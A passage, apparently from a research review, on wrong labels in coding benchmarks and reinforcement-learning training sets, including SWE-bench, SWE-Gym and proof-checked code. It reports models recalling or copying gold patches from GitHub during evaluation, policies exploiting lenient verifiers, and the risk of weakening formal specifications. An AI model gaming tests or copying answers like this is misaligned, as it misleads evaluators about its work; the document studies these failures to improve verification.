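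Such memorisation is common. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three reproduced the gold patch or the exact wording of the problem statement for some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini produced the new line of code and its line number. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and checked whether its answers contained details it had not yet been given. Every model they tested showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and could recall parts of the patch or tests for more than 18%.

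Chen and colleagues also renamed, reordered and rewrote the projects' code without changing what it did. The share of tasks solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. The same changes caused no such fall on tasks dating from after the models' release, so the changes had not simply made the tasks harder.

Comparing each passing patch with the gold patch can detect word-for-word copying, but it would miss the Django case, where remembering one name was enough to pass. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of other coding tasks, makes this comparison and finds too little overlap for word-for-word copying.

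### Making the tests stricter

The tests also accept some incorrect patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a way to add tests for parts of a fix that the original tests do not cover, and for plausible but wrong patches that they accept. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), these extra tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones, or about 20%. *SWE-Proof* (2026) puts the share at 26.8% for the patches in its own experiment.

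Both methods rely on the gold patch, so the tests they add can reject valid patches as well as wrong ones. Before the main experiment, the SWE-ABS team inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 tasks had tests tied to particular behaviour of the gold patch. They revised or removed those tests. In *SWE-Proof*, a new test counts against a model's patch if the patch fails it and the gold patch passes. Where the issue allows more than one behaviour, a valid patch that behaves differently from the gold patch could be counted as wrong, so the 26.8% may be too high.

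### Adding the missing details: SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's tests also come from project histories, but experts wrote a problem statement, a list of requirements and, where needed, the names and signatures that the code must use. In principle, this removes the problem of narrow tests, because a detail stated in the task is part of the specification.

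In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the advice. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The audit looked for over-strict tests, missing requirements, lenient tests and misleading instructions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) then repaired or removed two thirds of the tasks. The reviews of these 731 tasks differ widely on how many are faulty, partly because they counted different faults.

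| Reviewers | Share of tasks | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | 27.4% | Any of the four faults |
| OpenAI's engineers, five per task | 34.1% | Any of the four faults |
| Aggarwal and Hu's two judge models | 35% | Tests that reject a reasonable correct fix |
| Dan and colleagues | 66% | Every task repaired or removed |

About half of the tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or removed had faults in the grading scripts or the computing environment, such as tests that ran out of memory. In 141 of these tasks, or 19% of the benchmark, the tests required something the task did not state.

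Reviewers also disagreed about lenient tests. OpenAI's engineers chose these as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for its agents. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* checked 100 random tasks and found that leniency was the most common problem. It also describes a task in which the human fix was wrong. The developers of a program called flipt had written an "is not one of" operator that did the same as "is one of". The test expects "3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4" to be false, so a correct program fails.

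Dan and colleagues repaired tasks by changing the instructions and did not edit tests to fit them. If a test checked behaviour that the gold patch added, the instructions had to state the behaviour but not how to program it. If a test depended on how the gold patch was written, they discarded the task, because stating that detail would give away the solution. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, then wrote a solution from the new instructions. Dan and colleagues kept the new instructions only if this solution passed the tests. This procedure produces an independent solution, which the 2024 annotators had to imagine, but one passing solution cannot prove that every correct solution would pass.

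A model with internet access can look up the gold patch instead of remembering it. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied the gold patch from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. On the repaired benchmark, with access to such sites blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks.

### Maintainers as judges

Tests check what a program does, but a maintainer also has to work with the code afterwards. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written the patches. The maintainers also reviewed 47 gold patches and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47 years before.

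METR treated this 68% as the highest rate that a model could be expected to reach, and scaled the models' results accordingly. After scaling, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and they would not have merged about half of the passing patches. Only some of the rejected patches were wrong. These had bugs or broke other code, which makes them false positives of the tests. Others did what the issue asked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Unlike human contributors, the models also had no chance to respond to comments.

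METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues, which is hard to reconcile with Aggarwal and Hu's 61%. The samples differ, since Aggarwal and Hu looked only at flagged tasks and at patches from the best systems. The standards differ too, because maintainers who reject a third of the gold patches will also reject some working patches that failed a narrow test. METR's sample is too small to show that narrow tests are rare.

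Real merge decisions could supply many labels, but they depend on who submitted the code. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter's attributes explained more about whether a pull request was merged than any other group of factors, for both people and AI agents. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers about changes that had passed a project's automatic checks. For changes that reorganise existing code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI-written version than a human one, and 21 were more willing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes maintainers who closed pull requests because they looked AI-written. Most of the closures it covers came with no comment.

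A dataset labelled by merge decisions could therefore contain the same program twice, marked correct when a human wrote it and incorrect when a model did. A verifier trained on it could learn to identify who wrote the code instead of whether it is correct. METR avoided this by hiding the author.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards in advance. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Each task's blocking criteria cover anything that would stop the maintainer from merging the change, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, its score also depends on qualities such as readability.

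The method comes from the benchmark's first version, presented in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) and designed to limit both kinds of label error. On complex tasks, a model adjusts the tests to the names and wording in the submitted patch, so a solution like the ones that failed in pylint could still pass. Each task's author also writes a valid solution unlike the reference and tries to get a deliberately bad one accepted. Cognition doesn't treat the project's merged code as the standard, and in 80% of the tasks in version 2.0 the reference solution differs from the merged pull request.

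A patch can pass every behavioural test and still fail here. One task in the first version was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a program prints. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. Lu and colleagues agree that the output is the same, but the patch fails a blocking criterion because if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` prints, the lines of a single warning could end up in different places.

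FrontierCode 2.0 also puts more weight on unstated requirements. If the instructions describe a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the patch may have to fix both. OpenAI's first audit might have called a test for the second bug too wide. Its later audit objected only to unstated requirements that a developer could not reasonably infer, which is close to Cognition's position. The sympy task would still be unfair by that standard, because a developer told about a missing root has no reason to infer that the function should also handle non-prime values of p. In less clear cases, the label depends on how much the maintainer expects a competent developer to infer.

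The best model in Cognition's October results, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The gap between this and the 99.4% on the repaired SWE-bench Pro doesn't show how many working patches are unfit to merge, because the tasks differ and the FrontierCode score includes quality. Lu and colleagues withheld the first version's tasks to keep them out of training data. This makes it harder for a model to memorise the solutions, but prevents outsiders from auditing the labels as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

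## Wrong labels in a training set: the SWE-Gym audit

Faulty tests do a different kind of damage in a training set, because the model learns from them. SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 tasks for training models to fix bugs in real Python projects. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They built it from issues and pull requests, as Jimenez and colleagues had built SWE-bench, but used 11 other projects. They spent about 200 hours getting old versions of these projects to run. They checked the tests themselves much more simply, admitting a task if the gold patch passed more tests than the original code did.

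The hidden tests supply the labels, which determine the policy's reward in reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues also used test results to train a verifier that picks the most promising of several attempts. Using the verifier raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 20.6% to 32.0%.

When a policy trains on SWE-Gym, it writes every patch that gets a label, so the data are on-policy. But the admission check tries only the gold patch, so it can't detect tests that reject other correct fixes or accept wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* looks for both kinds of error and then measures how they affect training.

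### Judging each assertion, then running a patch

An assertion is a single check inside a test, such as checking that a function returns 5. The researchers had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the assertions in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks. For each task, each model read the issue, the tests, the gold patch and the surrounding code, and judged whether any assertion could reject a correct patch. The researchers did not show either model how often the task had been solved.

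If both models found nothing wrong, the task was cleared. Otherwise, each model wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the gold patch in the suspect detail, and ran the tests on it. A task counted as having a false negative only if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it considered it a reasonable reading of the issue. The models also reviewed each other's patches and debated the verdict for 374 tasks, mostly ones on which they had disagreed or been unsure. This cleared 171 of those tasks.

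One of the faulty tasks comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. The issue is a request to make the function `list_accounts_for_parent` return its results in pages. The hidden tests also require paged results from `list_organizational_units_for_parent`, which isn't mentioned in the issue. Both models wrote patches that fulfilled the request, and both patches failed the hidden tests.

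Of the 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these cases involved behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth of them.

The researchers tried to repair many of these tasks by adding the missing requirement to the issue. In another moto task, the issue asks for an error when a user removes a permission that doesn't exist, but the test also requires the exact error message. Qwen3.5-9B solved this task in none of eight attempts with the original issue, and in seven of eight after the researchers added the message. Across 154 repaired tasks, its successes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. Its average did not change when the researchers retested it on 92 tasks they had left unchanged.

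This is good evidence that the missing details mattered, though some repairs also hint at the fix. For one task from dvc, a data versioning tool, the repair had to name the function that the test calls, which also shows where the fix belongs. The researchers accepted 184 of 588 attempted repairs. They released the repaired tasks and those without a false negative as SWE-Gym-Verified, which has 1,087 tasks.

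### Unsolved tasks and wrong patches that pass

The researchers measured each task's difficulty by how many times Qwen3.5-9B solved it in eight attempts. They drew a training set of 512 original tasks, including 77 that the model had never solved and 435 that it had sometimes solved. Even without counting tasks that they could repair, 57 of the 77 never-solved tasks (74%) had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 85 of the 435 sometimes-solved tasks (20%).

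Some difference is expected, since such a test makes a task harder to pass. But a difference this large means that a task with no successes is more likely to be faulty than merely hard. *The Verification Horizon* reports a similar pattern. It used a model to judge each task as a whole, and low-quality tasks were much more common among those that a policy never solved. The model was better at recognising unclear instructions than at recognising tests that don't match the instructions. Its best F1 score for the match between instructions and tests was 81%, measured against human annotations.

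To find false positives in SWE-Gym, Claude and GPT labelled 1,854 distinct patches by Qwen3.5-9B that had passed the tests. A patch counted as wrong only if both labelled it incorrect and a script confirmed the error. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the gold patch, but a different output on the suspect patch. For example, a script showed that one patch to pandas, a data-analysis library, ignored an existing option called `into`.

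By this rule, 26.1% of the passing patches were wrong. Another 37.3% were undetermined, and the two models agreed that the remaining 36.6% were correct. The rule catches patches that break something that used to work, but not patches that fix only part of a bug. The true share of wrong patches could therefore be well above a quarter. Unlike the false negatives, these errors were common at every difficulty level, making up between 19% and 36% of the passing patches.

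### Why equal rewards teach nothing

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method of reinforcement learning. For each task, the policy writes a group of patches, in this case eight. In the standard form of GRPO, a patch with reward r has the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. An update makes patches with a positive advantage more likely and patches with a negative advantage less likely.

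| Patches that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a passing patch | Advantage of a failing patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none pass | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 0 | none fail |

If all eight patches fail or all eight pass, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) A test that rejects every correct fix therefore wastes computing time but hardly changes the policy.

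The tests for the moto task about paging also check a function that the issue doesn't mention. In two of the training runs, the policy wrote 40 patches for this task, in five groups of eight, and 30 of them failed only the test for that function. No patch passed in four of the groups. In the fifth, one patch passed because it had also changed that function. In standard GRPO, one success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65, which strongly reinforces doing more than the user asked.

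One pandas task, which the model sometimes solved, is to add a warning when someone uses a feature that is due to be removed. The hidden test requires the warning to match the official wording exactly. In one group, all eight patches added a warning. Two used the official sentence and passed, while four others failed only this test. If those four were otherwise correct, accurate labels would have changed their advantage from −0.58 to +0.58. Over several groups, 15 patches failed only this test, and 11 of them passed once the researchers removed the check on the wording.

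Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, or groups in which all rewards are equal, but neither filter involves checking the tests. In three training runs on the 512 original tasks, 2,365 groups had unequal rewards. Of these, 461 (19.5%) came from faulty tasks that the model had sometimes solved before training, and only 21 came from faulty tasks that it had never solved. Dropping the never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the faulty tasks but only 4% of the groups through which faulty tasks affect the policy.

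Only some of these groups contain a wrong label. The researchers removed the suspect assertions from 20 faulty tasks that were sometimes solved, then reran the tests on patches that had earned no reward. In 26 of the 49 groups with unequal rewards, at least one rejected patch now passed. If these tasks are typical, about 10% of all the groups the policy learned from contained a patch that failed only because of a suspect assertion.

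### How far to trust the verdicts

Running a patch proves that the tests reject it, but deciding whether the patch is a reasonable reading of the issue takes judgment. In a task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the issue reports that a function adds a dimension to "a numpy array with 0 dims". It traces the problem to another function and demonstrates it on the number 2, and the hidden test also uses a plain integer. One model judged that the issue covered only arrays, so the test checked more than the issue required. The other judged that a fix which leaves integers wrong doesn't resolve the issue. The researchers counted such contested cases as false negatives, but only 128 of the 1,091 verdicts were contested.

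Two of the researchers also checked a sample of 105 items without seeing the verdicts. For 45 assertions the audit had flagged, they judged whether the issue or the project's code settles what the assertion checks. Both said it was left open for all 8 assertions from never-solved tasks, but only 25 of the 37 (68%) from sometimes-solved tasks. Among 30 assertions from tasks the audit had kept, one researcher found three left open and the other found one.

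The verdicts are therefore least certain for the sometimes-solved tasks, which matter most in training. The two models agreed on 68% of a sample of 37, but with a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Multiplying the 20% of sometimes-solved tasks judged faulty by 68% gives about 13%, and counting only verdicts confirmed by both models gives the same share. Never-solved tasks are still faulty more often, with a confirmed fault in 68% of them.

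The human evidence on false positives is weaker. One researcher agreed with the audit on 10 of 15 patches that it had marked as wrong, and the other agreed on 12. Each also rejected one of the 15 patches that the audit had marked as correct.

*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) provides a larger set of human labels. Two annotators compared the issue with the pull request for all 2,438 SWE-Gym tasks and found a mismatch in 44.3%, compared with 13.6% in the researchers' own study of SWE-bench Verified. Some mismatches, such as a gold patch that introduces a new bug, do not necessarily make a test reject correct fixes. The SWE-Gym audit found a false negative in 82% of the tasks whose tests or patch the annotators had marked as going beyond the issue, and in 37% of the others. Among sometimes-solved tasks, the gap was smaller, at 46% and 25%. The annotators labelled whole tasks rather than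 assertions, which may explain part of the disagreement between their labels and the audit.

### Training on the audited tasks

To test whether the errors affect what a policy learns, the researchers compared training sets of 512 tasks each. The audited set had the same number of never-solved tasks as the original set and nearly the same average pass rate. Only 42 of its tasks had a repaired issue, so the comparison mostly tests the effect of replacing faulty tasks with sound ones. In the filtered set, the researchers replaced the 77 never-solved tasks with more tasks that were sometimes solved. They trained Qwen3.5-9B three times on each set, with different random seeds, and then tested it on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and most of the repaired SWE-bench Pro.

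| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with added tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Training on the audited set produced scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the original set. The scores of individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged over the two benchmarks, all three audited runs gained more than any original run. The closest pair differed by only half a point (+2.8 and +2.3). If the choice of set made no difference, the audited runs would take the top three places one time in 20. This is reasonable evidence of a gain, but it comes from one model and one training method.

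The pass-rate filter cut the share of groups with no reward from 20.7% to 8.3%, as intended, but it also kept every faulty task that was sometimes solved and added 12 more among the replacements. The filter's result is less certain than the audit's because one poor run on SWE-bench Pro accounts for its low average gain. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points, higher than the original set's but still lower than the audited set's.

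The comparison probably understates the benefit of auditing for someone using SWE-Gym as released. The original set already excluded unclear issues and known defective pull requests, and 15% of its tasks were never solved, compared with 54% in the pool it came from. Matching on pass rates is also imperfect, because faulty tests lower a task's pass rate even if the task is otherwise easy, so apart from the faulty tests, the original set's tasks may have been easier than the audited set's.

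The researchers could not separate two possible reasons for the gain. The audited set has fewer groups that reward wrong patches, and its never-solved tasks are solvable, so the policy sometimes learns from them. *The Verification Horizon* also reports that removing low-quality tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but not on SWE-bench Verified.

### When stricter tests help

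The last row of the table shows the effect of adding tests against false positives. The researchers turned the scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests, covering 143 of the 512 audited tasks. The score fell by 0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and rose by 1.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, well within the variation between seeds.

Training rewards on the 143 tasks fell by about 13 points. They fell by about as much when the researchers applied the new tests to patches from the runs that had trained without them, so the drop doesn't mean that the policy had changed. In the two runs compared, the policy trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the policy trained without them.

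This is weak evidence that false positives are harmless. In a sample of passing patches from training, the new tests caught only a quarter of the false positives, and about half of the false positives were on tasks that had no new tests. Many tasks had none because every passing patch except the gold patch was wrong, so the researchers had no independent correct patch to show that a new test was fair. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they could miss an improvement in correctness.

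Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, did find a gain from strengthening the tests. They examined 17,861 training tasks from three other collections. In 5,351 of them (30%), the tests gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch that a model had written from the issue alone. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks, then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 tasks, once with the old tests and once with the new ones. The model trained with the new tests solved 59.1% of SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the one trained with the old tests reached at most 55.5% in 350 steps.

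Every task in this experiment got stricter tests, compared with only about a quarter of the tasks in the SWE-Gym experiment. That could explain why one study found an effect and the other didn't. But most of the comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use one run per training set, and in the SWE-Gym study, runs on the same training set with different seeds differed by up to 6.7 points on SWE-bench Pro.

Liu and colleagues also found that a policy trained on 7,500 tasks whose issue, tests and gold patch agreed did better than one trained on 7,500 tasks that had failed this check. An ordinary dataset contains both kinds, so filtering it should bring a smaller gain. A policy they trained on unchanged tasks from a single collection, R2E-Gym, scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while the one trained on the 7,500 tasks that passed the check scored 65.0%. Both scored 38.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro. These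 two runs also differed in settings, but the result shows that a policy can learn a lot from tasks with imperfect labels.

### Random errors and repeated errors

There is a theory of how much label error reinforcement learning can tolerate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO under the assumption that errors are random. Suppose that the tests accept correct programs at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, and let J = t − f. If w is the share of the policy's programs that are wrong, then

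rate of change of w = −η (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive, w falls towards 0, and label errors only slow this down. If J is negative, w rises towards 1. If J is 0, as it is for a test that rejects every patch, w doesn't change. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a model to write Python with randomly altered rewards.

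The test suite in the first section's example accepts 80% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7, and the theory predicts that the policy would still learn to write correct programs. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments by Lv and colleagues, randomly flipping 40% of the labels did little harm. But a test suite repeats its errors, and a policy can learn to exploit or avoid them.

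Egashira and colleagues studied such repeated errors by training models on arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid that format and eventually scored about as well as with accurate labels. False positives did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model's accuracy levelled off lower. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model began to write code with invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

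The verifier's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. A verifier that accepted answers too high or too low within a set margin caused a plateau. One that accepted errors in only one direction made fewer mistakes at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

The false negatives in SWE-Gym are harder for a model to avoid than those caused by a forbidden format. Switching formats works for every arithmetic question, but each faulty software task may require a different function name or message. Egashira and colleagues note that if a verifier rejects every answer in some domain, the model can't learn that domain at all.

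Correcting the labels can help in mathematics too. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 38.5% of the answers a standard checker marked wrong were correct. The checker often rejected them because they were written in a different form. Early in training, it marked every answer wrong in half of the groups, but only 35% of the groups had no correct answer. A small model that recognised these missed answers made training faster and improved the final scores. In SWE-Gym, a better checker would not be enough, because a correct fix can make the program behave differently from what the hidden test requires.

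In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed correcting the training signal instead, using estimates of the verifier's error rates. Their method also assumes that the errors are random. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested one of these corrections on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. It did no better than ordinary GRPO, and neither did a method that drops groups with equal rewards. They also showed that one well-known result on training with wrong answers came from a dataset in which at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. With those removed, a model trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on right answers.

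Their other experiment is closer to SWE-Gym because the errors came from human annotators. The task was to turn questions into database queries, and 372 of 600 reference queries needed correction. Models trained on the uncorrected queries scored 5 to 12 points lower.

The SWE-Gym runs also suggest that faulty labels do more than slow learning. On 100 tasks set aside for choosing when to stop training, the score of the policy trained on the original set rose from 46.8% to 52.5% in 30 steps, then fell to 48.0% by step 80. The policy trained on the audited set finished at 53.0%. If learning had only been slower on the original set, the score should have kept rising.

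## Formal specifications and model-written tests as sources of labels

Many SWE-Gym labels were wrong because developers had written the tests for one particular fix. A formal specification instead defines what any acceptable program must do, and a proof checker can label programs against it without human graders. Having a model write new tests for each task is an easier way to avoid human graders.

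### Sound and complete verifiers

Wilf and colleagues define soundness and completeness for a verifier. For a given task, let Y be the set of correct programs and Z the set of programs the verifier accepts. The verifier is sound if every program it accepts is correct (Z ⊆ Y), so it has no false positives. It is complete if it accepts every correct program (Y ⊆ Z), so it has no false negatives.

Test suites are usually unsound, meaning they accept some incorrect programs. If the only test for a prime-number checker uses the number 3, a program that answers "yes" for 3 and "no" for every other number will pass.

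Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and Verus is a proof checker for programs written in Rust. Both are sound with respect to the formal specification, as long as the checker has no bugs. Neither is complete, and a theorem from 1953 implies that no checker for a general-purpose programming language can be both sound and complete. Programmers help the checker by adding proof annotations to the code, such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. For a loop that searches a list from left to right, the invariant might be that no element checked so far is the one wanted. Without a suitable invariant, the checker may reject a correct program.

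### A certified sort that returns nothing

Wilf and colleagues illustrate formal verification with a specification for sorting that requires only that the output be in order. Here is a similar specification in Dafny, with a program that meets it.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is the postcondition. It requires that no element of the output b is larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no elements out of order, so the proof goes through. The specification needs a second postcondition:

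```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

This requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. One ordinary test, such as sorting [3, 1, 2], would also have shown that the empty list is a wrong output.

### What still depends on the author

When a test suite supplies the labels, the share of passing programs that are correct depends on how often the programs' author writes correct code. A sound checker accepts only programs that meet their formal specification, so its "correct" label is equally reliable whether a person or a model wrote the code, even after the model is trained further. The only remaining doubt is whether the specification matches what the user wanted.

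The harm from a weak specification still depends on who writes the code. A programmer asked to sort a list will almost certainly write a program that sorts, so the weak specification above would give the right label. A model trained with a reward for every accepted program might learn to return an empty list, which the specification would wrongly label as correct.

Rejections also depend on the proof's author, because the checker rejects a correct program if its proof is too weak. Wilf and colleagues trained their model only on accepted programs, because a method such as GRPO would have penalised correct programs that the checker could not prove.

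In this system, one model proposes formal specifications and another writes code and proofs for them. Training on every program regardless of the checker's verdict cut the share of problems solved at the first attempt by about half on all three benchmarks. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications the first model proposed were well-formed. A weak specification does little harm here. It only makes the exercise easier, because the specification is the whole task and doesn't have to capture what a user wants.

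### Training a policy against a proof checker

When there is a user, the policy must not be able to change the specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the specification in advance and has the policy write the code and the proof annotations. The policy can run the checker, read its error messages and revise its work for up to 20 turns.

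An integrity audit takes precedence over the checker. It compares the submitted specification with the original, clause by clause, and fails any submission that has weakened, strengthened, dropped or added one. It also looks for commands that tell the checker to assume something instead of proving it. The reward for a submission is

s = Ω − 1 (if the specification has changed) − 3 (if the proof relies on a forbidden assumption) + 2 (if the proof is complete and the audit finds nothing wrong).

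Ω is the share of required facts that the checker proves, weighted by type of fact. Suppose a task has two postconditions and four safety checks, such as not reading past the end of an array. When the policy writes the code, postconditions have weight 1 and safety checks have weight 0.5. If the checker proves half of the postconditions and all of the safety checks, Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 ≈ 0.67. A full proof scores between 2 and 3, and a legitimate partial proof scores between 0 and 1. A proof of an altered specification scores at most 0, and one that relies on a forbidden assumption scores at most −2.

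On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, this training raised the share of test tasks with verified code from 66.1% to 93.5%. With a reward of 1 for a full proof and 0 otherwise, the share reached only 71.0%, largely because the policy learns nothing from a group of eight failures. On SWE-Proof, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. These scores are somewhat optimistic, since Ma and colleagues report results for the version of each policy that did best on the test tasks.

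The experiment also shows how often a proof checker rejects correct code. A second model, trained only to write proof annotations, rewrote the annotations in the policy's submissions without changing the code. In 165 of 1,589 test episodes on DafnyBench, the policy's submission failed with its original annotations but passed with the new ones, so about 27% of the failures were false negatives.

Each SWE-Proof task pairs a SWE-bench Verified issue with a formal specification for a small Python program that models the required behaviour. A proof therefore covers only that program, not a patch for the real project. A further experiment trained the policy to submit both a verified program and a patch. Before this training, it fully verified the program in 76.1% of the test tasks, but its patch passed the project's hidden tests in only 59.6%. So in at least 16.5% of the tasks, a verified program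 came with a patch that failed, though some of those patches may have been correct, since SWE-bench's tests can be too narrow. After training, the best rates were 88.1% for the program and 72.5% for the patch.

### How often formal specifications miss the intent

Holding the specification fixed stops the policy from weakening it, but the specification may have been weak from the start. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) tests for this. To the usual proof that the code meets the specification, it adds a proof that the specification allows only the output the code produces. Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition only requires the result to be at least a. For a = 3 and b = 5, the specification also allows the wrong answer 3, so the second proof fails.

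Only 43.1% of the DafnyBench programs passed both checks, compared with 61.3% and 76.2% in two smaller collections. At most 57% of DafnyBench's specifications are too weak, because some programs may have failed only because a good specification allowed several right answers or Dafny missed a proof that exists. Zeng and colleagues also note that DafnyBench's designers did not set out to collect complete specifications. Many were probably adequate descriptions of existing code. But Ma and colleagues removed the code and left the specification as the only statement of the task, so some of the programs behind their 93.5% may do less than the originals.

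Experts make these mistakes too. An earlier review found wrong specifications in five of 50 expert-written examples in one collection. Zeng and colleagues found nine more examples with an ambiguous specification or faulty code, bringing the total to 14, and they could repair only eight.

Ma and colleagues cite two studies, including *VeriEquivBench*, as evidence that models weaken specifications when they also write the code. Zeng and colleagues gave three 2025 models four attempts each at writing both the code and the specification for that benchmark's new problems. The best model produced a matching pair for only 2.65% of the problems. Many of the matching pairs were simplified programs that did not do what the user had asked, so code and specification can match exactly and both be wrong.

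The other study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026), tested three models on preparing 303 C functions for the VeriFast proof checker. It compared the preconditions and postconditions in the output with those in the input. When the input described the function in ordinary language, the models weakened 114 of 909 specifications (12.5%). When the input was already formal, they weakened 2 of 1,818. This suggests that the main problem is translating from ordinary language. The 12.5% is uncertain because the human reviewers often disagreed about what the descriptions meant. The models also had no reward to gain from weakening a specification, whereas a policy in training would.

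In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured translation errors without relying on human reviewers. They gave models 581 Codeforces problems to turn into Verus specifications, then converted each specification into a program that accepts or rejects concrete inputs and outputs. Some of their test cases came from Codeforces "hacks", inputs that contestants devise to break each other's solutions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. These scores are upper limits on accuracy, since a faulty specification can pass a finite set of tests.

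Many of the errors were specifications that accepted invalid inputs or wrong outputs. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the tests had checked only that a specification accepts valid inputs and correct outputs. It lost another 19 points on tests that check whether the specification rejects invalid inputs and wrong outputs.

How an error in a specification affects the labels depends on where the error is. Agarwal and colleagues use the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. A postcondition that allows any position of the number lets wrong programs pass. If the precondition doesn't require the list to be sorted, a correct binary search fails because it doesn't work on unsorted lists. A precondition that is too narrow also lets wrong programs pass. If it rules out lists with repeated numbers, a program that mishandles repeats can still be verified.

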